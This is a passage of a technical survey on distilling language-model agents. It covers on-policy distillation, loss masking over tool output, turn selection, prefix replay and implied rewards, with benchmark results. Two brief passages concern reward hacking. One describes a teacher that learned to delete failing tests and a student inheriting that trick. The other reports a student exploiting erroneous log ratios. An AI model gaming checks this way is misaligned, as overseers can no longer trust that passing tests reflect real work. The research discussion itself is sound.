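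These numbers come from upper bounds, so the real requirement for recordings could be smaller. Sriraman and colleagues prove a lower bound for all methods using recordings, but at this length it covers only target errors below about 0.00003. Another of their constructions shows that the requirement can also be very large at larger errors. In it, two possible teachers agree until the last of the 200 steps, and any earlier slip sends the run to a dead end where both behave identically. A recording can distinguish them only if the first 199 steps contain no slips, which happens about once in 1.3 billion recordings.

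The exponential growth matters only when a typical demonstration contains several slips. The 17 billion falls to about 100 with 20 steps instead of 200, and to about 76 with 200 steps and a 1% slip rate. The construction also depends on slips leading to dead ends, but real teachers often notice a typo or a bad edit and correct it. A recording of that correction could be more useful than a perfect demonstration, because it shows the student how to recover.

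The theorems also make strong assumptions. NAIL, the general interactive algorithm, has to know the slip rate and the noise distribution. It also keeps a weight for every policy in $\Pi$ and raises the weights of those that best explain the teacher's answers, which is impossible to do literally with a neural network. A variant for teachers that always make the same choice doesn't need to know the noise, but the proper action must stand out from the noise.

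### Running sums and word problems

Sriraman and colleagues first tested practical versions of these methods on a synthetic task. A small transformer had to add 31 numbers modulo 7, writing the running total after each one. At a 20% noise rate, the teacher sometimes wrote a random total, and after its first wrong total it gave only random answers. Fewer than 0.3% of its recordings were correct throughout.

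With the noisy teacher, behaviour cloning learned nothing, and neither did standard on-policy distillation with forward or reverse KL, even after more than a million teacher interactions. The two practical versions of NAIL reached perfect accuracy. Their main difference from standard on-policy distillation is that the student generates text *greedily*, always choosing its most probable token, instead of sampling.

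Greedy decoding matters here because the teacher's answers also become random once the student makes a mistake. A student that samples its tokens makes more mistakes, so it loses the teacher's help early. When the recordings had no noise, behaviour cloning learned fastest, as Foster and colleagues' theory predicts, while sampled distillation with forward KL stayed near chance.

The experiment therefore supports only the narrow claim that interaction helps when the student's own behaviour keeps it in states where the teacher can still give good advice. The test is also harsh, because the teacher never recovers from anything. Sriraman and colleagues also tried shorter sums and lower noise rates, and found that a little noise in the recordings sometimes made behaviour cloning learn faster, possibly because it exposed the student to more varied situations.

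A more realistic test used GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. The teacher was a Gemma 3 model with 1 billion parameters, and the student had 270 million. The clean and noisy versions of the teacher were the same model sampled at different temperatures. At a temperature of 1, the teacher solved 59.9% of the test problems. At a temperature of 4, which makes unlikely tokens far more common, it solved none and often wrote random characters.

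The student started at 9.1%. With the noisy teacher, behaviour cloning and both standard forms of on-policy distillation left it at 0%. The greedy versions kept improving and passed the starting score. A student can therefore learn from a teacher whose own attempts always fail, but developers could avoid this problem by turning the temperature down.

In the clean condition, which is closer to normal practice, all the interactive methods clearly beat behaviour cloning, and those using forward KL reached about 40%. Slips at a temperature of 1 might explain part of that advantage, but the student may also have been unable to copy the teacher, which was about four times its size.

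### A teacher that the student cannot copy

Foster and colleagues' main guarantee assumes that some setting of the student's parameters reproduces the teacher. If even the best available student disagrees with the teacher on 1% of the teacher's steps, more demonstrations cannot remove those mistakes, and Foster and colleagues show that the $T^2$ problem can return. With 100 steps and at most one mistake per step, the bound is again 100 mistakes. DAgger's bound may be far lower if the teacher can recover from a mistake with little further error, but only if some student of that size does well on the states the students visit.

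Interaction may help here because the student doesn't have to copy everything. Foster and colleagues give a two-step example in which the teacher's first move follows a very complicated pattern, but the second move can correct any first move. A student that learns from recordings must learn the pattern, while an interactive student can make a bad first move and learn only the correction, which takes far fewer attempts. In the sandbox, the complicated part might be the teacher's choice among hundreds of equally good search commands, and the correction might be opening the right file afterwards.

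*Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation* describes a related result by Viano and colleagues (2026). Their interactive method can match the teacher's performance if the student can represent how good each action is for the teacher, even if it can't represent the teacher's behaviour. The result doesn't directly cover the usual form of on-policy distillation, where the student matches the teacher's probabilities instead of learning each action's value.

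Interaction does not always overcome the limits of a small student, though. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) finds that the error from ordinary next-token training can exceed the best achievable error by a factor proportional to sequence length, and that efficient algorithms are unlikely to do much better in the worst case. It leaves open whether interactive algorithms can avoid this limit. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) proves that, without further assumptions about the task, access to a teacher cannot guarantee efficient computation. Even when the data contain enough information for good imitation, extracting it may require an impractical amount of computation.

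The explanation based on small students also fails to account for some successes. Sriraman and colleagues point out that on-policy distillation works well when the teacher was trained with reinforcement learning and has the same architecture as the student. Such a student can represent the teacher in principle, although training may not find the right parameters. The noisy-teacher explanation covers this case, but their experiments don't show how much of on-policy distillation's advantage in real training runs it explains.

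### The direction of the KL as a rival explanation

Some of the apparent benefit of interaction may come from the change of loss that usually accompanies it. *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation* shows that with several teachers, forward KL leads the student towards the ordinary average of their probabilities, while reverse KL leads it towards a *geometric mean*, which multiplies the probabilities and takes a root. Suppose one teacher gives the right edit 99% and the wrong one 1%, while another is uninformative and gives each 50%. The best student gives the right edit about 75% under forward KL and 91% under reverse KL. If the second teacher instead strongly favours the wrong edit and gives the right one only 0.1%, the best student gives the right edit about 50% under forward KL and 24% under reverse KL.

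This could matter even with one teacher, because the analysis can treat the student's starting policy as a second teacher that the student should not forget. Reverse KL would then preserve confident knowledge well but be vulnerable to confident errors. Neither effect requires the student to discover anything by acting.

*On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* varies the source of the rollouts and the direction of the KL independently. Across two families of language models and tasks in science, medicine and arithmetic, forward KL performed well regardless of the source. Reverse KL was much more sensitive to the source and did better on the student's own text.

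### Imitation error and general skill

The theorems bound how closely a student imitates its teacher, or how much worse it performs, on the kind of task it trained for. They don't identify the skills it acquires. Suppose two students fix paging bugs equally well, one after training on recordings and the other after practising in the sandbox. The second may have learned how to repair a repository it has broken, but a competent student rarely breaks one, so this skill hardly affects the measured error. The bounds also don't establish whether the skill would carry over to a website or an unfamiliar set of tools.

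An inspector also can't use the absence of student rollouts as evidence that a model lacks agentic abilities. If the teacher can carry out a 200-step plan and a cloned student almost always reproduces the teacher's runs, the student can carry out the plan too, even though it never acted during training.

*On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* provides some evidence about wider skills. Training on the student's own text, with either direction of KL, improved performance on harder versions of Countdown, a puzzle about combining numbers to reach a target. But the advantage did not reliably last through later reinforcement learning on automatically checked answers. And because Countdown tests arithmetic, these results can't show whether practice in an environment teaches general skills for acting there.

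## How training works when the student uses tools over many turns

A model solving a Countdown puzzle has no tools, and its output changes only the text in its context. In a sandbox, the model writes commands that edit or delete files, and what it reads next depends on what those commands did. *TurnOPD* (2026) and *SAGE-OPD* (2026) both point out that an early action can change all later observations, and therefore the situations in which the teacher has to give advice.

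### The masked loss

To leave tool output out of the loss, the training program gives each token a *mask* $m$, which is 1 if the token counts towards the loss and 0 if it doesn't. Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Dense Is Not Enough*, use essentially this loss:

$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\sum_{t,i} m_{t,i}\;\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(\cdot\mid c_{t,i})\,\|\,q(\cdot\mid c_{t,i})\big)}{\sum_{t,i} m_{t,i}}\right].$$

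Here $t$ is the turn, $i$ is the position of a token within it, and $p_\theta$ and $q$ are the student and teacher as before. The context $c_{t,i}$ is everything before the token, including all earlier tool output. The average is over rollouts from a frozen copy of the student.

Suppose the student spends three turns on the page-count bug, and the two models' probabilities differ only at the first token of each turn. In turn 1, the student gives 50% to opening the right file and 50% to opening another one, while the teacher gives them 70% and 30%. In turn 2, each model has the same probabilities for padding, cutting and rounding up as it had in the earlier example. In turn 3, after reading that two tests have broken, the student gives 80% to submitting its patch and 20% to undoing the padding, while the teacher gives them 5% and 95%.

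| Turn | What the student writes | Student tokens | Total reverse KL | What the sandbox returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A command to open the right file | 10 | 0.09 | 200 tokens of code |
| 2 | The padding edit and a command to run the tests | 20 | 2.91 | 300 tokens of test log |
| 3 | A command to submit the patch | 10 | 1.91 | Nothing |

The loss for this rollout is (0.09 + 2.91 + 1.91) / 40 = 0.12. The 500 tokens of tool output have a mask of zero, so they add nothing to the numerator or denominator. Without the mask, 93% of the tokens in the loss would come from the sandbox, and the student would mostly train to match the teacher's predictions of what the code and logs contain.

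The test log still affects the teacher's predictions. The teacher gives submission a probability of only 5% because the log in its context shows the two failures. If the program left out the log or substituted one from a different attempt, the teacher's probabilities would apply to a situation the student was never in. The two models may need the context formatted differently, though. In one software repair system, when a stronger model takes over a run, the program rewrites the system message and earlier tool calls in the format that model expects but keeps their content.

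Because the rollouts come from a frozen copy, this loss treats each turn's history as fixed. The padding edit led to the trouble in turn 3, but its update depends only on the 2.91 in its own turn. For the update to depend on the 1.91 as well, the program would need the later term, which most developers leave out.

### When the history goes wrong

DAgger's guarantee is useful only if the teacher can recover easily from the student's mistakes. A language model teacher may also give worse advice in states it would never have reached itself. For example, Fu and colleagues' teacher kept giving high scores to a student's repeated text.

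Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TCOD*, looked for this problem in ALFWorld, a text game in which the model does household tasks such as heating an object and putting it somewhere. They distilled a general teacher with 30 billion parameters into students with 0.6 to 4 billion. The gap between student and teacher grew during training for the two smallest students, and their success rate fell to almost zero. The larger students learned, but their total gap over a rollout started at about 1,000 and only later settled at about 60. Within a rollout, the gap grew from turn to turn.

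*On-Policy Distillation with Curriculum Turn-level Guidance for Multi-turn Agents* (2026) similarly reports that the teacher assigned steadily lower probability to the student's text over the course of a rollout, and that longer training did not help.

A growing gap is only indirect evidence of bad advice, though, because a teacher should disagree strongly when the student is about to submit a broken patch. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the gap could come from a student that can't imitate the teacher or a teacher that has become uncertain, and their measurements don't distinguish between these causes.

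Their remedy is to control how many turns the student plays. In one version, the student is limited to one turn at first, and the limit rises during training. In the other, the program replays most of a successful run by the teacher and lets the student finish it. The student takes over earlier and earlier until it plays the whole task. The table shows success rates on ALFWorld for students that learned from a 7-billion-parameter teacher already trained on the game with reinforcement learning. The teacher scored 85.7%.

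| Student | Before training | Fine-tuning on teacher's rollouts | Ordinary on-policy distillation | Short rollouts first | Teacher starts, student finishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 7.9% | 32.1% | 65.7% | 81.4% | 77.9% |
| 7 billion | 9.3% | 54.3% | 75.4% | 82.1% | 86.4% |

A 1.7-billion-parameter student with the general teacher rose from 0.3% under ordinary distillation to about 24% with either remedy. A 4-billion-parameter student gained only one or two percentage points.

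These results did not replicate well. Sun and colleagues started from the same training configuration, used five random seeds, and again paired a 7-billion-parameter teacher with a 3-billion-parameter student. Ordinary distillation reached 40.4%, and the two remedies reached 39.5% and 40.7%. Their 1.7-billion-parameter student did not collapse either, and ordinary distillation from a 32-billion-parameter teacher raised it from 5.8% to 36.4%. This wasn't an exact replication, because the teachers were different models and the 7-billion-parameter one, at 71.4%, was weaker than Wang and colleagues'. But it suggests that small students trained over many turns risk collapse only with particular pairings and settings.

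### Letting the teacher take over

Another response to bad histories is to have the teacher deal with them in person. Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, built training data for software repair this way:

1. The program picks a random turn between 0 and 30.
2. The student works on the bug until that turn.
3. The teacher takes over and works until it submits a patch or runs out of turns. Nobody tells it that another model wrote the earlier part.
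4. The program runs the unit tests and discards the rollout if any fail. It also discards rollouts in which a model repeats the same action three times in a row or reads files twenty times in a row.
5. The student trains on the teacher's turns as ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

In one rollout, the student had to fix a program for checking configuration files that rejected a list of files to ignore. It spent 29 turns rereading the same few source files in chunks of fifty lines. The teacher read two more chunks, found the two places where the code accepted only a single string, wrote a script to reproduce the error and fixed it.

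Training on expert corrections needs a different loss mask from teacher scoring. When the teacher scores the student's tokens, the loss has to include those tokens to penalize the padding edit. With expert corrections, the student learns to imitate every token in the loss, so the mask has to exclude the student's own turns. A student with 32 billion parameters resolved 31.2% of the issues on SWE-bench Verified before training, 31.8% after training without this mask, and 40.0% after training with it. The mask made no difference for a student with 7 billion parameters.

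For the larger student, the teacher was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the best results came from mixing corrections with complete teacher rollouts. A mixture of 961 of each resolved 39.0% of the 500 issues, 23 more issues than training on 2,000 complete rollouts. Adding more complete rollouts to the mixture raised this to 40.0%, compared with 36.0% for 3,000 complete rollouts and no corrections. So about a thousand demonstrations that start after the student's own mistakes helped more than the same number that start from scratch. Later takeovers also seemed slightly better than early ones, at 32.6% for turns 16 to 30 and 31.0% for turns 0 to 6, but the difference was only eight issues.

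Lauffer and colleagues also fine-tuned students on their own successful rollouts, with no teacher involved. This did little for the smaller student and made the larger one much worse. Training on successful rollouts also reinforces any bad habits that did not prevent success. The filter for repetitive rollouts provides further evidence of this. It removed under 4% of the larger student's data, all of it from runs that had passed their tests, and leaving those runs in lowered the score from 40.0% to 36.4%. The poor results from self-imitation are not evidence against on-policy distillation, where the student's tokens become more or less likely depending on how the teacher scores them.

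Some of DAgger's theory no longer applies to this method, because the student's actions don't determine the next states after the takeover. But the rollout produces a finished patch that the program can test. The method is a mixed case for classification because it combines states the student reached, supervised targets, and a test result that determines which rollouts to keep.

### Choosing which turns to correct

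The masked loss gives every counted token the same weight, so turns with a large gap affect the student most. Sun and colleagues tested whether advice also helps most at those turns. They took rollouts from a student, restored the environment to its state at a chosen turn, and let the student play three turns from there twice, once with a one-sentence hint from the teacher and once without. They compared the probability the teacher assigned to the student's behaviour in each run.

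Across 286 such pairs, the gap at the chosen turn was a poor predictor of how much the hint would help, and in 37% of them the hint did not help. The turn with the largest gap was the most useful one to correct in only a third of the rollouts. This makes sense in the sandbox, where the student and teacher might disagree sharply about which search command to use, even when the choice doesn't affect the repair. They might disagree less about whether to rerun the tests, although the student may only notice its mistake by rerunning them.

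LENS-OPD turns this test into a training procedure. It limits the number of turns at first and raises the limit at a pace that depends on how well the student is catching up. In each rollout, it picks the turn with the largest gap, restores the state, and runs one continuation with a hint and one without. If the hint helped, the student is trained to match its hinted behavior without the hint, and the loss puts extra weight on tokens in that turn where the teacher is confident and the student disagrees. If the hint didn't help, that turn gets only the ordinary loss.

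With a 32-billion-parameter teacher, LENS-OPD raised a 1.7-billion-parameter student's success rate on ALFWorld to 47.9%, from 36.4% under ordinary distillation. For a 4-billion-parameter student, it raised the rate from 42.8% to 52.4% on ALFWorld and from 18.8% to 24.5% on WebShop, a simulated online shop. Another method that also checks future behaviour did better than LENS-OPD for the smaller student on WebShop and for the larger one on ScienceWorld, a text game of simple experiments. On ScienceWorld, the smaller student completed slightly more tasks with LENS-OPD than with ordinary distillation but got a lower score for partial progress.

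Large gaps were useful for choosing which turns to test, even though they were a poor basis for judging those turns. When Sun and colleagues tested the last turn of each rollout instead, success on familiar ALFWorld tasks fell by 7.2 points.

LENS-OPD also takes some account of consequences, even without the later term. Its loss still treats each history as given, but it chooses what goes into the loss by running the student forward for three turns, with no task reward, and checking where it ends up. This is a mild form of selecting behaviour for its effects. However, it measures those effects by the teacher's own probability, so it could accept a hint that led to a familiar-looking failure and reject one that led to an unusual success.

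### Replaying the teacher's history

LENS-OPD needs an environment that can run and rewind throughout training. ReOPD, the method in *Multi-Turn On-Policy Distillation with Prefix Replay* (Liao, Dong and colleagues, 2026), uses recorded rollouts by the teacher instead, so the student trains without an environment. The program picks a step in a recording and shows the student everything up to that point, including the teacher's earlier actions and the tool output. The student writes one action, the teacher scores its tokens, and the program moves on to another recording without executing the action.

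Liao and colleagues justify this with a bound on how far the training loss can be from the loss one would really want, which compares the student with an ideal adviser in the states it will actually reach:

$$\text{difference}\;\le\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\Big(2B\,\mathrm{TV}(d_t,\rho_t)+\mathbb{E}_{h\sim\rho_t}[\epsilon_t(h)]\Big)\Big].$$

At step $t$, $d_t$ is the distribution of histories the student would reach, and $\rho_t$ is the distribution of histories in the training data. TV is a distance between them from 0 to 1, and $B$ is the largest possible loss against the ideal adviser. The last term, $\epsilon_t(h)$, is the error from using the real teacher in place of the ideal one after history $h$. Training on the student's own histories makes the first term zero but may make the last one large. Training on the teacher's histories does the opposite. Nobody can measure $\epsilon_t$ without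 an ideal adviser, so the bound doesn't show which is better, but it does show why more on-policy data isn't always better.

As a teacher's recording goes on, it drifts further from what the student would have done, so ReOPD samples early steps more often. It picks step $t$ with probability proportional to $\kappa^t$, and the main experiments set $\kappa$ to 0.6. For a three-step recording, the probabilities are 51%, 31% and 18%.

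The experiments used Qwen3 models on two kinds of task, mathematics with a Python tool and question answering with a search engine. These are average accuracies:

| Task | Teacher | Student | Live on-policy distillation | ReOPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4 billion | 4 billion | 55.1 | 57.2 |
| Mathematics | 8 billion | 4 billion | 51.0 | 53.7 |
| Mathematics | 30 billion | 4 billion | 51.1 | 52.5 |
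| Mathematics | 30 billion | 8 billion | 56.5 | 56.8 |
| Search | 4 billion | 4 billion | 40.6 | 40.5 |
| Search | 8 billion | 4 billion | 39.1 | 39.0 |

Supervised fine-tuning on the same teacher's rollouts gave 46.1 in the first row and 45.0 in the second. ReOPD was at least four times faster per rollout than live distillation and made no tool calls. It also let a single student learn both tasks from one pool of recordings, with nearly the same results as live training.

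Liao and colleagues explain the gains in mathematics by arguing that a teacher is less reliable on the student's histories when the two models are very different. Their results only partly fit this explanation, because the 4-billion-parameter student gained least from the largest teacher. A separate experiment, which kept the 8-billion-parameter teacher as the scorer but took the recordings from other models, supports it better. The student did worse when the recordings came from larger or stronger models, so better demonstrations were less useful if the scoring teacher wouldn't have produced them.

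The comparison also changes two things at once. ReOPD uses the teacher's histories instead of the student's, and it concentrates on early steps, whereas the live version weights all steps equally. ReOPD did worse when it chose steps uniformly, so some of its advantage comes from emphasizing early steps. A live run could also emphasize them, much as Wang and colleagues' version does by starting with short rollouts.

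"No environment" also needs qualification. The recordings were left over from the teacher's own reinforcement learning, which used the tools heavily, so the student benefits indirectly from that interaction. The student's own training run has no sandbox, tool calls or task reward. Even a rule that covered any transcript produced by the student or an earlier copy of it would miss this run, because the teacher produced the histories.

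### Is live interaction needed?

Ordinary on-policy distillation takes both the history and the current action from the student, while ReOPD takes the history from the teacher and the action from the student. *Beyond On-Policy vs. Off-Policy* (Gao, Zou and Marttinen, 2026) treats these as two separate choices, in what it calls *hierarchical agent distillation*. The history and the tokens already written in the current action can each come from either model, which gives four combinations. In all four, the teacher supplies its full next-token probabilities.

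Suppose the student has padded the list and broken two tests. If the student also writes the next action, it might begin, "These failures look unrelated, so". The teacher can correct the first word, but its feedback on each later word has to follow from the student's bad opening. If the teacher writes the action instead, it reads the log and starts with a plan to undo the padding. This second arrangement is close to DAgger, and the history still comes from the student's own actions.

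Gao and colleagues trained three models with 8 to 14 billion parameters on four tasks: ALFWorld, WebShop, office work with applications such as email and spreadsheets, and question answering with tools. The teacher was a frozen copy of the student with written guidance about the type of task. These are the success rates for Qwen3-14B:

| History | Current action | Tool questions | Office work | ALFWorld | WebShop |
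|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | 19.8% | 7.8% | 42.3% | 9.1% |
| Teacher | Teacher | 84.9% | 75.2% | 72.1% | 75.6% |
| Student | Teacher | **85.2%** | **77.5%** | **74.5%** | **79.4%** |
| Teacher | Student | 84.3% | 74.8% | 72.6% | 76.0% |
| Student | Student | 79.1% | 70.9% | 67.8% | 67.9% |

Training on student histories with teacher actions ranked first in 10 of the 12 model-task pairings. Ordinary on-policy distillation ranked last in all 12, though it still greatly improved on the untrained student.

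This agrees with Liao and colleagues that replayed teacher histories can beat fully live distillation, but it suggests a different reason. If the student's histories were the main problem, they should have hurt even when the teacher wrote the action, but they mostly helped. Gao and colleagues also tested the teacher's advice directly, on histories with an uncorrected error. The teacher either wrote the whole action or completed one the student had begun. For Qwen3-14B, 83.8% of actions were appropriate when the teacher wrote everything, compared with 60.2% when it had to continue from the student's reasoning and half of its command. The student's unfinished action seems to cause much of the harm that Wang and colleagues, and Liao and colleagues, attribute to its history. However, this teacher had guidance on common mistakes, so it may have handled bad histories better than an ordinary teacher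 would.

The same results give a rough estimate of how much live interaction helps. Only the arrangements with student histories need a live environment during training, since the teacher's histories can come from recordings. Across the three models, the best live arrangement beat the better of the two recorded ones by 1.9 to 3.4 points on office work, ALFWorld and WebShop. On tool questions, it ranged from 0.3 points better to 0.6 points worse. These differences are small compared with the tens of points that every arrangement gained over the untrained student.

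Training on the student's own histories mattered more when the student had to recover from mistakes. At least 82% of the training examples with student histories contained an earlier uncorrected mistake, compared with at most about 19% of those with teacher histories. When Gao and colleagues started trained students partway through runs that had already gone wrong, the student trained on its own histories with teacher actions was the best at correcting the error and finishing the task. Students trained on teacher histories had outperformed ordinary on-policy distillation when starting tasks from the beginning, but they lost that lead when starting from these runs.

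Ordinary on-policy data was also useful as part of a mixture. For Qwen3-14B, an equal mixture of all four combinations beat the best single one on every task, by 0.5 to 3.3 points, and removing the fully student-written examples worsened the mixture's results. Saving most of those examples for the second half of training improved the final result by another 2 to 3 points on the three tasks tested. Wang and colleagues' schedules similarly start with little exposure to the student's long, messy rollouts and increase it later.

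The studies disagree most sharply about training on purely recorded data. Wang and colleagues and Liao and colleagues found that fine-tuning on the teacher's rollouts was far worse than live distillation, by 33.6 points in one case. Gao and colleagues found that training on the teacher's histories and actions was clearly better than live distillation. Two differences may explain this. Gao and colleagues trained their students on the teacher's full probabilities for the recorded text, whereas fine-tuning uses only the tokens the teacher generated. Their students also had the same architecture and starting parameters as the teacher, which is close to the case in which recordings should be enough according to theory.

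The kind of environment probably matters too. A Python calculation or search query usually leaves only its output, so a student that has only seen the teacher's histories can ignore a bad result and try again, but a bad edit stays in the repository. In ReOPD, the teacher would penalise the padding edit, but the student would never read the two failures that follow or practise undoing it. Results from Lauffer and colleagues suggest that such practice helps with real software issues. However, their study did not compare it with replay, and Liao and colleagues did not test replay on software repair.

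## Whether outcome information reaches the student through the teacher

Liao and colleagues trained students on replayed histories with no sandbox and no task reward, but the teachers had already learned from both. The claim that on-policy distillation involves no reward is therefore also disputed. It is true of the student's own training if nobody scores the student's attempts. But a teacher that learned from test results gives higher probabilities to actions that tended to pass the tests, and the student learns to match those probabilities. A teacher that has read the correct answer can pass on information about it in much the same way.

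### Recovering a reward from two models

As the case for the reinforcement learning view showed, maximising a task reward $R(x,y)$ with a KL penalty of strength $\tau$ amounts to distilling from an implied teacher $\pi^*$. This teacher is the reference model $p_0$ with the probability of each attempt $y$ at prompt $x$ reweighted by the exponential of its reward:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{p_0(y\mid x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\tau}}{Z(x)},$$

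where $Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logs and rearranging gives

$$R(x,y)=\tau\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{p_0(y\mid x)}+\tau\log Z(x).$$

Anyone who has both the trained model and its earlier version can recover the reward, except for the scale $\tau$ and a constant for each prompt. In the earlier sandbox example, where $\tau$ is 0.5 and passing the tests earns 1, the ideal trained model rounds up 88% of the time instead of 50%. The log ratio is +0.57 for rounding up and −1.43 for padding. Multiplying the difference of 2 by $\tau$ gives 1, the difference in reward between passing and failing. The constant is the same for every attempt at this bug, so it doesn't affect how they rank, but it can differ between bugs, so log ratios for different bugs are not comparable.

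If the student is an earlier checkpoint of the teacher, its first distillation update uses these log ratios as advantages. This update therefore ranks attempts in the same order as the tests would have, without anyone running the tests.

The formula also works one token at a time. For action $a$ in state $s$,

$$\frac{\pi^*(a\mid s)}{p_0(a\mid s)}=\frac{\mathbb{E}_{p_0}\big[e^{R/\tau}\mid s,a\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{p_0}\big[e^{R/\tau}\mid s\big]}.$$

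The right-hand side compares how well attempts tend to turn out after action $a$ with how well they tend to turn out from state $s$ in general. Suppose the reference model opens the right file half the time, and fixes the bug in 70% of those attempts but only 30% of the others. The ideal trained model opens the right file 65% of the time, so the log ratio for that action is +0.27. The score for opening the file already reflects the chance of passing the tests, even though they run many turns later.

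The teacher's probabilities already contain information about distant outcomes, so a discount factor of zero offers less reassurance than it seemed to, even though it limits the student's own update to the next token.

The formula also doesn't distinguish rewards that a model deserved from rewards that it got by cheating. If the teacher learned that deleting a failing test earns full marks, the log ratio favours deleting the test, and the student can learn to do the same even if its own training uses no checker. The student can't easily discover a new way to fool a checker, because it gets no signal when an attempt succeeds. For the same reason, it may get a low score for a correct repair that the teacher never learned to recognise.

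All of this assumes that the teacher reached the optimum of a KL-penalised objective. Real training stops early, and many developers leave out the penalty. Without the penalty, the optimal model would never fail, so the log ratio for a failed attempt would be minus infinity. In practice, the log ratio measures how reinforcement learning changed the model, which is related to the reward but not identical to it.

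### Turning up the implied reward

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning beyond Teacher*, use this relationship to change the distillation objective. With $p_\theta$ for the student and $q$ for the teacher, their Generalized On-Policy Distillation maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta}\Big[\lambda\log\frac{q(y\mid x)}{p_0(y\mid x)}\Big]-\mathrm{KL}(p_\theta\,\|\,p_0).$$

When $\lambda=1$, the reference model cancels out, leaving ordinary on-policy distillation. Ordinary distillation is therefore reinforcement learning on the implied reward with a KL penalty of fixed strength. Changing $\lambda$ adjusts that strength. The best student has probabilities proportional to $q^{\lambda}p_0^{1-\lambda}$. With $\lambda=0.5$, the best sandbox student would round up 73% of the time, between the reference model's 50% and the teacher's 88%. With $\lambda=1.25$, it would round up 92% of the time,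 more often than its teacher.

The change to the training program is small. Each token's advantage becomes

$$\log\frac{q}{p_\theta}+(\lambda-1)\log\frac{q}{p_0},$$

so the program also has to run the reference model. At the start of training, when the student and the reference are the same model, $\lambda=1.25$ simply multiplies every score by 1.25. A padding edit that scored −3.0 now scores −3.7.

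Yang and colleagues started with a Qwen3 model of 4 billion parameters and used reinforcement learning to make one copy better at mathematics and another better at code. They then distilled these teachers back into the original model, on the same problems. The scores are averages over four mathematics competitions and three code benchmarks:

| Model | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 15.4 | 52.4 |
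| Teacher for that subject | 46.0 | 61.2 |
| One teacher, ordinary distillation | 46.5 | 60.8 |
| One teacher, $\lambda=1.25$ | 48.0 | 62.1 |
| Both teachers, ordinary distillation | 46.4 | 60.6 |
| Both teachers, $\lambda=1.25$ | 47.7 | 62.0 |

Ordinary distillation roughly reproduced the teachers, and scaling up the implied reward took the students slightly past them. With enough training, the mathematics teacher nearly matched its student. Another 100 steps of reinforcement learning raised the teacher only to 46.9, a smaller gain than the student made in 50 steps of distillation. But when Yang and colleagues trained the teachers for 1,200 steps, the mathematics teacher reached 51.9 and its student 52.2. In code, the student still led by 1.2 points. The method may therefore have been mostly a way to continue the mathematics teacher's training in the same direction using little compute.

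Their teachers also trained without a KL penalty, so the derivation applies to them only loosely. Outperforming the teacher doesn't prove that the reward interpretation is right. A rival method that extrapolates the models' weights without further training scored 62.6 in code with both teachers, although it scored below the teacher in mathematics.

An experiment with a smaller student of 1.7 billion parameters provides better support. It compared two reference models, the student's initial version and the teacher before reinforcement learning, and the earlier teacher worked better in both subjects. The derivation predicts this, because the difference between a teacher and its earlier version isolates what reward training changed, while the difference between a teacher and a smaller student also includes everything else the larger model has learned.

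At $\lambda=1.5$, training could become unstable and scores could fall. Yang and colleagues suggest that the student was exploiting tokens whose log ratios were erroneously high. This would be reward hacking, a familiar problem in reinforcement learning, even though the method has no explicit reward.

### Does it matter how the teacher learned?

If outcome information passes through the teacher, a teacher with more of it should be more useful. Sang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond GRPO and On-Policy Distillation* with a 1.7-billion-parameter student and a fixed set of mathematics problems with checkable answers. They could use the problems to train the student directly with reinforcement learning, or to train a larger teacher first and then distil it into the student. During distillation, the student learned to match the teacher's probabilities, first on text the teacher wrote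 and then on text the student wrote.

They compared three kinds of teacher: an off-the-shelf Qwen3 model, the same model after supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's answers, and the same model after reinforcement learning on the problems. These are the student's scores on two mathematics benchmarks:

| How the student trained | MATH | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, no teacher | 75.9 | 19.8 |
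| Off-the-shelf 8-billion teacher | 71.5 | 15.0 |
| Supervised 8-billion teacher | 76.9 | 22.1 |
| Reward-trained 8-billion teacher | 79.3 | 25.2 |
| Off-the-shelf 14-billion teacher | 72.8 | 16.7 |
| Supervised 14-billion teacher | 77.6 | 23.2 |
| Reward-trained 14-billion teacher | 78.6 | 24.6 |

Students taught by off-the-shelf teachers did worse than those trained directly with reinforcement learning, and students taught by reward-trained teachers did best. The same order held for a Llama student in mathematics (55.4, 59.8 and 62.1 on MATH) and a Qwen2.5 student in code. Extra computation doesn't explain the gain. Training through the 8-billion-parameter teacher took about four times as much computation as direct reinforcement learning, but when Sang and colleagues gave the student's own reinforcement learning a similar increase, the student reached only 76.1 on MATH.

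The comparison between supervised and reward-trained teachers is less decisive. The gap on MATH was 2.4 points with the smaller teacher and 1.0 with the larger one, and each score has a standard error of nearly a point. Sang and colleagues give no test scores for the supervised teachers, so the reward-trained ones may have been better teachers simply because they were better at mathematics.

All of these teachers had some reward in their training history. Thinking Machines describes the off-the-shelf Qwen3-8B as a model that had already learned reasoning through reinforcement learning. The supervised teachers copied gpt-oss-120B, an OpenAI model that had also been trained with reinforcement learning. The experiment is good evidence that more outcome information on the relevant problems makes a teacher more useful, but it can't show how a teacher without any would do. If any reward in a teacher's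 history counted, almost every student of a modern language model would count, including one that was only fine-tuned on the model's text.

### A base model and its reward-trained twin

The most direct test uses a teacher that differs from the student only in having been trained with reinforcement learning. Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics problems with reinforcement learning, then distilled the result into a fresh copy of the base model. Reinforcement learning took 70 steps to reach the teacher's score on AIME'24, a mathematics competition. Distillation reached that score in under 10 steps, and the reverse KL between student and teacher fell almost to zero.

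Thinking Machines attributes the difference to search. Reinforcement learning uses most of its computation to try strategies and find which ones work, whereas distillation only has to learn the successful strategy. It estimates that distillation took 50 to 100 times less computation overall, partly because it also worked with shorter texts and smaller batches. This reduction applies only once the teacher exists. Producing the first student took the teacher's 70 steps as well as the student's own, so the two runs together used more computation than reinforcement learning alone.

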